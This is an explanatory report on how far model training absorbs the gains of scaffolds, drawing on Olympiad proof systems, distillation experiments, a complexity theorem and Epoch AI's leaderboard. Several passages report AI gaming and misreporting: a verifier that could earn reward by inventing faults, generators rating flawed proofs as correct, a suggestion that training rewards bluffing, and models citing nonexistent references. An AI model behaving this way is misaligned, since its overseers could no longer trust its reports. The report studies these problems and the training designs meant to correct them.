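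More room to reason doesn't help a model that can't detect its own mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote a proof and judged it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Huang and Yang had avoided this problem by having the model grade the proof in a separate request. DeepSeek tried to correct the tendency through training.

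Its researchers collected 17,503 problems and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to write a report on a proof and give it a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier earns

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The reports' average quality, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

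The proof-writing model, or generator, had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. Provided the output has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. A generator that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect earns nothing. One that describes the flaw accurately earns 0.24. With a proof that has minor errors, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection at most 0.50. A complete proof, correctly recognised as complete, earns 1, so the best policy is to find the faults and repair them before answering.

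As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling.

All this is unusually direct evidence that a developer set out to train checking into a model. The results are less direct evidence that this worked. Shao and colleagues report one-shot scores mainly for 91 easier problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judged by DeepSeek's own verifier. On harder problems, the model often identified its proof as invalid but reached its 128,000-token limit before it could fix it. Its proofs improved substantially when a simple scaffold returned them for up to seven revisions.

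DeepSeek's model had learned to check proofs, but it still needed a scaffold to organise the checking, and the one used for the gold-medal result was much bigger than Huang and Yang's. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then rewrote the best proofs using the critical reports, for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90.

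### QED-Nano: a small model taught by a large one

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this ability would fit into a model with 4 billion weights, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, including wrong ones, because the model could still learn from those how to write a proof. It picked up the length of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs more readily than the reasoning, and sometimes rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially on problems it got wrong.

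Reinforcement learning reduced the rambling. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, with points for intermediate steps and deductions for common errors. A smaller model then graded 16 attempts per problem against the scheme, and training favoured the higher-scoring attempts, much as in DeepSeek-R1. A small model seldom writes a perfect proof, but it can still learn from partial marks.

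The next table gives average scores on two proof benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| QED-Nano (after reinforcement learning) | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| QED-Nano in a scaffold | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |

With the scaffold in the table, the model writes a pool of proofs, merges randomly chosen ones over several rounds, and picks a winner by comparing the results in pairs. This added about 0.7 in log-odds on both benchmarks and raised the small model to its teacher's level, but used 2 million tokens per problem instead of 94,000. Gai and colleagues, who used QED-Nano in a later experiment on distilling scaffolds, considered this scaffold far too large to distil because a single run was several times longer than any text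 they could train on.

Qu and colleagues also used a scaffold during training. The model worked in short stretches, and after each one a second model summarised its progress for the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this made little difference to what the model could do in a single stretch, but the model improved more from one stretch to the next. The training had taught the model to use a scaffold better, which is close to the opposite of absorption. A person who examined some of the proofs found that a scaffold helped mainly by correcting serious but fixable mistakes.

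### Aletheia: the loop on research problems

Google DeepMind improved its model and its loop together. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 an internal version of Deep Think matched the July 2025 version on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench with about a hundredth of the computation. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the newer version scored up to 90% with more computation.

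The company built Aletheia around this model. Aletheia's verifier can approve a solution, pass it to a reviser for small fixes, or send the problem back to the generator for a fresh start. Feng and colleagues, who cite Huang and Yang's loop as a similar design, found that when the model was given a finished proof without its earlier reasoning, it identified flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest it may miss these flaws at first because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

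Aletheia scored 95.1% on the 30 advanced problems, with less computation than Deep Think used for its best score. (A blog post called *Aletheia* gives the figure as 91.9%.) On 30 problems, the gap between 90% and 95.1% is about one and a half problems. The difference was clearer on PhD-level exercises, where Deep Think levelled off at a much lower score and Aletheia beat it at every amount of computation tested. Aletheia offered solutions to fewer than 60% of those exercises and admitted failure on the rest, which saves mathematicians a lot of reading. More than 82% of the solutions it offered were right.

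Beyond contest problems, Aletheia worked out a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human help, using methods from another branch of mathematics that were unfamiliar to the experts who had posed the question. Google also ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. It solved four on its own, though Feng and colleagues note that most of the solved problems turned out to be fairly elementary. Research also required tools that Olympiad problems don't need. Without web search, the model invented references, and even with it, the model sometimes attributed a theorem to a real paper that doesn't contain it.

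### Full marks in 2026

At the next IMO, in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July 2026, the problems were no longer hard enough to separate the best systems. Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, both scored 42 out of 42 under official grading, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. According to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026), companies got the problems only after the students had finished, and the rules banned human help. Deedy Das, an investor, reported full marks for four more systems, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out that AI agents graded those.

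The cleanest result for a bare model comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. The model wrote four solutions to each problem with no scaffold or tools, and a panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. Opus 5 could write up to 256,000 tokens per solution, almost eight times the reasoning allowance that had limited Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. A single response had room for the drafting, checking and rewriting that Huang and Yang had spread over many requests. One solution still hit the limit, and Anthropic reran it at a lower effort setting.

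Weaker models still gained from scaffolds. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared the AutoFyn scaffold with each developer's own coding agent on the 2026 IMO problems. AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, from 20.7 points to 32.0, past the gold cutoff of 29. It added only 2.0 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and nothing to Claude Fable 5's, which was perfect either way. Absorption would produce this pattern. But Fable 5 had no room to improve, so these results can't show whether a scaffold would still help it on harder problems. Aletheia's results on PhD-level exercises suggest it might.

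Model-based checking still missed some errors. Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, scored 30 in the official contest with a search-and-verify scaffold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two different sets of model graders had given its proofs about 32, and concludes that both sets missed the same errors. Repeated checks are therefore less independent than the q⁵ calculation assumes.

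Gold-medal scores had also become cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test by the coding-tool company Cline in which the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents. Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, roughly $17.

### Seven to twelve months

Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025, which is the capability level to match. Four simultaneous or later results could mark the end of the absorption time.

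| Date | System | Months after the loop | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's and Google's entries | 0 | unreleased; scaffolding partly or wholly undisclosed |
| November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 | needed a very large scaffold |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 7 | runs parallel chains of thought; evidence from a different test |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 12 | may not have been the first |

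The best estimate is seven to twelve months. Deep Think sets the lower end if parallel reasoning inside a commercial product counts as part of the model, and if the version on sale in February was as good as the internal one from January. Opus 5 meets the strict definition, but a bare model may well have reached the level in the spring. The IMO is held once a year, so there was no new exam on which to test a model released in March, and the 2025 problems and their solutions had been public for months.

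The starting date is also uncertain. In July 2025 the loop had solved only three of its five problems without a hint. By 1 October it had solved all five without hints, using three different models. Counting from that date reduces the range to four to ten months.

The other two measures give different durations. The officially graded record of 35 points stood for a year, mainly because there was no new paper to sit in between. Open-weight models caught up in four months, when DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a scaffold to reach that level well before any model had clearly done so without one.

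## Experiments on what training can and cannot take over from a scaffold

A commercial model that overtakes an older scaffolded one usually differs from it in size, data and training, which makes it hard to tell why it does better. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running a model in a scaffold, training a copy of the model on the results and testing the copy without the scaffold. Some copies have beaten the scaffolded original, while others recovered less than half of the scaffold's gain. Much of the difference depends on how much searching and record-keeping the scaffold did, and how much the copy could write before answering.

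### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) is a Go program that learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. For each board position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability, p, and predicts who will win, v. A search program serves as the scaffold. Before each move, it simulates 1,600 continuations, mostly of moves that look promising. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.

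Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to minimise

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is +1 or −1 depending on who actually won, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a 20% chance and the search spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training pushes the network's figure towards 60%. The next search starts from that better guess and finds stronger moves still, which become the next training targets.

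After 40 days and 29 million games, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. (A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) The network without search, which played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. That was 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that had used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in October 2015. In about two years, training had therefore produced a network that played almost as well without search as the earlier program had with it.

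But search still added 2,130 points to the final network, which extrapolates to odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search. One reason is that the search uses the network it trains, so it improves whenever the network does. Another may be that some positions require working through a long sequence of moves, which is hard to do in one pass through a network. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn "ladders", forced sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early.

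### Training a model to skip the steps

Language models can absorb some procedures completely. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama 2 model with several prompting methods, kept the final answers and threw away the intermediate text. They then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers immediately, without supplying any correct answers. On the first two tasks below, they ran the method eight times on each question and kept the majority answer.

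| Task | Direct answer | With the prompting method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a biased opinion in the prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |

The method was to rephrase the question before answering it in the first two tasks, and to rewrite the prompt without the misleading material in the third. A scaffold that splits an evaluation into parts and merges the results also distilled well.

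Rephrasing explains only part of the model's rise to 98.0%. When Yu and colleagues trained it on majority votes among its own direct answers, with no rephrasing, it still reached 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement came from practising a simple task on filtered answers. The coin flips are better evidence that the model learned from rephrasing, because the same control gave no improvement on them.

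Distillation failed to transfer chain-of-thought reasoning on complex mathematics to the student model. But the student in these experiments had to answer without writing any steps, a much stricter condition than commercial models have to meet when they are trained to absorb a scaffold's gains. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 replaced step-by-step prompting by learning to write the steps themselves.

Tsilivis and colleagues studied what happens as a model gradually stops writing its steps. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to keep a running total that wraps round at a fixed number n, as a clock does at 12. The models first learned to write every intermediate total, and the researchers then removed these totals from the training examples one by one. The models found it hardest to work without the written totals when n was prime. For the same number of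 weights, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, which suggests that the models didn't just assign one step to each layer. They seem to have found shortcuts, which would explain why their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as they did more steps without writing them.

The written steps can still be essential to learning. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer and the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden bits is odd. Finding the hidden bits from questions and answers alone is computationally hard. The transformer first learned the function with written steps, then retained it when the steps were removed. Training with temporary written steps can thus produce a bare model that direct training would be unlikely to produce.

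### Students of the same size

Gai and colleagues asked how much of a search scaffold a model can absorb without getting bigger. In their small-scale experiments, the base model was a two-layer transformer with about 680,000 parameters. They ran it in a scaffold, recorded every step, and trained student models of the same size to write out the whole record without the scaffold.

One task was to produce correctly nested strings of 64 brackets, using four kinds of bracket. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, on a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar version, which matched the training data, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar version reversed how often each kind of bracket appeared in the first task and favoured longer solutions in Sokoban.

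The first scaffold backtracks. Write V(s) for the probability that the base model will finish correctly from a partial solution s, and V(s, a) for the same probability after it takes step a. The scaffold takes back the step with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s, a) / V(s)),

where ε is a small minimum. If a Sokoban move cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the scaffold undoes it three times in four. The second scaffold, which Gai and colleagues used only on Sokoban, is the classic A* search. It keeps a queue of board states and always expands the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of moves so far and h is the box's distance from the target. The base model narrows the search by picking the two most likely moves from each state.

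No student of the same size reached its teacher's accuracy. Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the base model, and those that started from the base model did about as well as it did. The students still fell short of their teachers when Gai and colleagues varied the number of records from 1,000 to 20,000, lengthened the training, mixed in ordinary solutions and added unfamiliar puzzles.

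The students were at a greater disadvantage than the comparison suggests, because the backtracking teacher had outside help. One of its checkers ran an exhaustive search to see whether the Sokoban puzzle was still solvable. Some of the records showed the student the resulting scores, but at test time it had to produce its own, so it had to learn the checker's task as well as the backtracking. A* is a cleaner test of whether a model can learn to organise a search, because its distance formula is trivial. The A* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones, and the students still fell far short.

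### Bigger students, simpler scaffolds and longer reasoning

Gai and colleagues then tried students of a dozen sizes. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest outperformed their teacher on both versions of the task. With A*, every student scored below the teacher, though the gap shrank from 65 percentage points for the smallest student to 13 for the largest.

Simplifying the scaffold also helped. In the bracket task, a simpler version of backtracking deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds a mistake, and the model writes them again. A student of the same size learned to request these deletions itself, but still needed a small program to carry them out. On familiar strings, the student scored 97.0% and the base model 94.7%. Gai and colleagues count this as recovering the teacher's accuracy, though a teacher with a perfect checker scored 99.6%. On unfamiliar strings, the best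 student scored 68.0%, the base model 65.0% and the teacher with the perfect checker 87.3%.

In the third experiment, on the length of reasoning, Gai and colleagues trained models to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operators, modulo 11, one operation at a time. Each model learned to write a different number of steps, from none to all 20, before answering. At test time, a scaffold could sample 16 candidates for each step, keep one that matched the correct calculation, and back up if none did. With the scaffold, accuracy was high however few steps the model had learned to write. Without it, accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and models trained to write 19 or 20 steps did as well as they did with the scaffold.

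So the bare model had to write out almost the entire calculation before it could do without the scaffold. Because this experiment involved no learning from the scaffold, it shows that longer reasoning can replace a scaffold, but not that a student model can learn to do what a scaffold does.

### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues tested a more realistic scaffold on Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. At the bottom, the model writes separate solutions to a competition problem, and at each higher level it reads a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one. The scaffold doesn't check any of the answers. Gai and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the student, on runs that had ended in a correct answer, so that it learned to write out the whole tree in a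 single call.

The model solved about 31% of the test problems alone, and the largest tree, with 85 calls, raised this to 43.6%. The student models levelled off near 36%, recovering about two fifths of that gain. They recovered most of the gain from small trees but did badly on trees with three levels of merging. Fine-tuning more of the model's weights made little difference, and the option tested in most detail added 2.2 points.

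Switching to a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. But the larger model was already better at mathematics, so its score combines gains absorbed from the scaffold with ordinary progress in models.

Gai and colleagues also tried the tree on QED-Nano, the small model for Olympiad proofs that Qu and colleagues had trained on a much larger model's work. On 300 problems of medium difficulty, they compared the model's first attempt with the tree's final proof. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, and the model's context window holds 262,000. They trained no student because the small trees showed no clear gain and the large tree's record was too long to train on. They ran each problem only once, and 300 problems may have been too few to reveal modest gains from the small trees.

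### The path-finding theorem

Gai and colleagues explain the gap by what a model of a given size can compute. They make this precise with a problem about maps of one-way streets. A model can check whether a street runs directly from one junction to another by looking up one entry in a table, but it has to combine many such lookups to check whether any route leads from a start s to a target t.

A simple scaffold can do the combining by breadth-first search. It starts at s, prompts the model for the streets that leave that junction, adds any new junctions to a list, and repeats this for each of them until it finds no more. The model answers only the easy question about a single junction, while the scaffold keeps the list of junctions already found.

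The formal version uses three classes of problem. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with very little memory, logarithmic in the length of the input. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰ (NL ⊄ TC⁰), but nobody had proved it when Gai and colleagues wrote.

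Let A be the table for a map with N junctions, with A_uv = 1 if a street runs from u to v. If NL ⊄ TC⁰, then:

1. The question "is A_uv = 1?" is in AC⁰, and breadth-first search can decide whether t is reachable from s with at most N² such questions and memory proportional to N.
2. A fixed-depth transformer of polynomial size can't decide this correctly for every map if its reasoning is limited to T(n) = ⌈c · log₂(n + 1)⌉ tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is any fixed whole number.

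The proof of the second part starts from the earlier result that a fixed-depth transformer computes only functions in TC⁰, under standard assumptions about its numerical precision. Adding a chain of thought of logarithmic length T(n) keeps the model in that class. With an alphabet of k symbols, there are k^T(n) possible chains, a number that grows only polynomially with n. A circuit can check them all in parallel and answer yes if a valid one leads to yes, which adds just two layers. Path-finding is complete for NL, meaning that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NL into it. If a TC⁰ model could solve path-finding on every map, all of NL would therefore be in TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption.

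The theorem's limit on reasoning is extremely tight. A map with 1,000 junctions has a table of a million entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so with c = 1 the model can write only about 20 tokens. Claude Opus 5 could write 256,000 tokens for each Olympiad solution. A model with enough room can list the visited junctions and carry out the search itself. The theorem doesn't rule this out and, if anything, supports longer reasoning.

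The theorem is also a worst-case result. A model that fails on a few contrived maps might still handle every map that anyone needs. The theorem doesn't directly explain the experiments either, because those students were trained to write out complete search records far longer than it allows. Their failure may be due more to the difficulty of keeping a queue in order, estimating a checker's score, or recovering from a mistake in a long text.

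The training method may matter too. All the students that learned from a scaffold learned by imitating finished records, so a student that makes a mistake at test time may face a situation its training never covered. Commercial reasoning models also learn by reinforcement on their own attempts. Gai and colleagues didn't test that, or any model close to the size of a leading one.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

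*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that a student the same size as its teacher did overtake its scaffold. The student, Qwen3-8B, first writes an answer without the scaffold. A frozen copy of the original model then reads that answer along with the scaffold's notes, and training moves the student's probabilities at each token towards the copy's. The student thus gets corrections to its own text and never has to reproduce the scaffold's transcript.

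One of the scaffolds classifies texts. It looks up similar labelled examples, drafts an answer, looks up examples for and against the draft, and then chooses a final answer. Zhao and colleagues tested it on criminal charges from LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, and on types of chemical reaction. The legal results are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Set-up | Criminal charges | Chemical reactions |
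|---|---|---|
| Bare model before training | 55.3 | 30.1% |
| Same model in the scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0% |
| Bare model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 90.0% |
| Bare model after learning from the scaffold | 69.5 | 90.8% |
| The last model, back in the scaffold | 68.4 | 83.6% |

The student passes the first two tests of absorption because it beats the scaffolded original and gains nothing from having the scaffold back. But on chemical reactions it barely beats ordinary reinforcement learning, which used correct answers and no scaffold. Most of its improvement there came from the labelled examples. The legal result is better evidence that the scaffold contributed. Both comparisons use each method's best score from repeated tests during training, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores.

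Zhao and colleagues also tried a mathematics scaffold in which the model writes a plan and then follows it. During training, the planner could see a reference solution, so the model learned from a scaffold that had information unavailable at test time. After this training, the model without the scaffold solved 69.5% of competition problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 66.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the scaffold but no reference solutions, the trained model solved 69.1%.

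Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o check 40 answers that the legal model gave without its scaffold, and it found references to specific past cases in 39 of them. This is a little alarming, because the model could no longer look anything up. It had learned to argue from precedent without any precedents to consult, much as Google's Aletheia invented references when it had no web search. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can absorb a way of reasoning but not live access to outside information.

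These scaffolds use two calls per question, so the results don't contradict those of Gai and colleagues, whose students also did well with small trees. Models may be able to partly absorb larger scaffolds too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model in a specialised scaffold and then runs it in a generic one. In the generic scaffold, the trained model outperformed the original model running in the specialised one, and kept over 80% of the behaviours that the original had shown only in the specialised scaffold.

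### SkillScaffold: help that fades during training

*SkillScaffold* combines a scaffold with reinforcement learning, which learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The model makes four unaided attempts at each task, then reads them and writes several skills, or short procedures for doing better. The method chooses between the skills by checking whether each would have made the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model then makes four more attempts with the best skill, or without one if none seems to help. The success rate in these later attempts was 21.1 points higher on tasks where all four unaided attempts had failed, and slightly lower on tasks where all four had succeeded.

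On training tasks where skills had helped early on, the model's success rate without skills later rose by 17 to 65 points. Choosing the tasks this way inflates the gains, because the model had probably failed some of them through bad luck and would tend to do better on a second test even without more training.

Comparisons on separate test tasks are fairer. In the household simulation ALFWorld, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 85.6% and SkillScaffold 94.8%, with no skills supplied in either test. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the scores were 36.5% and 45.1%. In an ablation where the model learned to write skills but never acted on them, it still scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop. Using the skills therefore accounts for about 4 points on each benchmark, slightly less than half of SkillScaffold's advantage over ordinary training.

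WebShop also provides some evidence that absorbed procedures work on unfamiliar inputs. SkillScaffold beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9.1 points on kinds of product left out of training, slightly more than on the kinds included.

Training with a scaffold can also leave a model dependent on it. A model trained with Evolving-RL, a rival method, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% without them, though on ALFWorld it did no worse without them. SkillScaffold may avoid this dependence because the model makes half of its attempts at every task unaided.

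### SIA: what weight updates added

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite question of what training can supply that a scaffold can't. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. After each run, Claude could either rewrite the scaffold or start a round of reinforcement learning. It rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then turned to reinforcement learning.

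| Task | First scaffold | Best after scaffold edits | Best after weight updates as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast graphics-chip code (1,500 / running time) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The scaffold edits were mostly good software engineering. Claude added tools, fixed answer extraction, passed compiler errors back to the model and automated the search for good settings. The weight updates changed the model's solutions. In the most striking case, GPU code ran about 12 times faster once the model had learned ways of arranging memory and calculations that it had not used in any scaffold.

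Hebbar and colleagues describe this as knowledge that no scaffold could supply, but their own results make that doubtful. On the gene data, the first trained model added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones. Any engineer could put those lines in a scaffold, though Claude's search hadn't found them. A bigger problem with the legal result is that the experimenters scored the model's attempts on the test questions during training, so part of the rise to 70.1% may be overfitting. The previous record they cite for that task, 45%, also looks low beside the 55.3 that Zhao and colleagues' much smaller bare model scored on a similar LawBench task, though the scoring and the number of charges differ.

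SIA kept its scaffold on throughout, so it doesn't measure absorption. Its results suggest that scaffold edits and training often improve different things, and that a developer who has run out of ideas for one may still gain from the other. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) goes further and claims that every fixed model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. The paper assumes this ceiling and only proposes the experiment that would test its account, which is to hold a model fixed while adding parts to its scaffold one at a time. A stalled search like Claude's can't show where such a ceiling lies.

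### Which scaffolds models should absorb first

Training should replace a scaffold's instructions first. A scaffold that makes a model rephrase a question, ignore a distraction or plan before answering only changes what the model writes, and a model can learn to write the same thing unprompted. The experiments with one or two model calls support this, as does the fact that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt soon made little difference to reasoning models.

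Training should also be able to take over verification loops once a whole loop fits into a single answer. The arithmetic experiment suggests that this can happen suddenly, since 18 written steps out of 20 weren't enough and 19 were. A loop might therefore keep its advantage through several generations of models, then lose it when a model has enough room to reason and the training to use it. The Olympiad results fit this pattern, although the models that matched Huang and Yang's loop had also improved in other ways.

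Scaffolds that search widely should stay useful for longer. DeepSeek's scaffold for Olympiad proofs made thousands of checks before its first revision, far too many for one context window. A model also can't compare separate runs from inside one of them, which is probably why voting still helped o1-preview. Training on the winning solutions can pass on some of the benefit, and a bigger model can pass on more. Small models should need this kind of scaffold the longest.

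Training can't give a model information that arrives only while the model is working, such as the output of a program, the contents of a web page or a patient's answer to a question. It can teach the model when to request such information and how to use it, so scaffolds will still need to provide tools but may not need to include instructions for using them. ARC puzzles are a borderline case because a model can apply a rule to a grid without running code, but less reliably.

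Absorbed skills may also be narrower than the scaffolds they replace. If so, an old scaffold should add more to a new model on unfamiliar problems than on the kind the model was trained on. A developer could check this by running the same scaffold on an old benchmark and a new one of similar difficulty. The bracket experiments and Tsilivis and colleagues' results suggest that absorbed skills are narrower, while SkillScaffold's results on new kinds of product suggest otherwise.

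This order assumes that a developer trains for the relevant behaviour. MAI-DxO's panel of doctors still helped GPT-5.5 a great deal on hard diagnoses, even though it consists largely of instructions and so should be one of the easier scaffolds to train into a model. This is probably because nobody had trained GPT-5.5 to decide which medical tests were worth paying for.

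## The record of leading models: how long each stayed on top

Each case so far follows one result on one test, and models soon scored near the maximum on most of those tests. Comparing leading models over several years requires a scale that can still distinguish between models as they improve. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale, and it combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. On this scale GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and its successors have typically led for about seven weeks.

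### How the index works

The index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), where α is the benchmark's slope, so each extra point of capability adds α to the log-odds. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

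A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the known scores, which cover 264 models on 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The procedure doesn't use release dates or computing power, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

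The index's formula has no term for the scaffold. Some of the benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, require a scaffold, and any help it gives is counted as part of the model's capability. The index does not rank scaffold builders' records, such as Poetiq's on ARC-AGI-2, separately. It can therefore measure time at the top and catch-up time for models, but not absorption time.

When a model has several reasoning settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark, so the model's index score may combine results from different settings. The score also doesn't account for what each setting costs. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild of the index, treats each setting as a separate model.

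### Eighteen leaders

In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed on top, from its release to the release of a higher-scoring model. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

The table below repeats the count with Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date is six days later in these data than in the earlier count, which lengthens o1's lead to 104 days.

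| Released | Model | Developer | Index score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 |
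| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
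| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 84 by 1 September |

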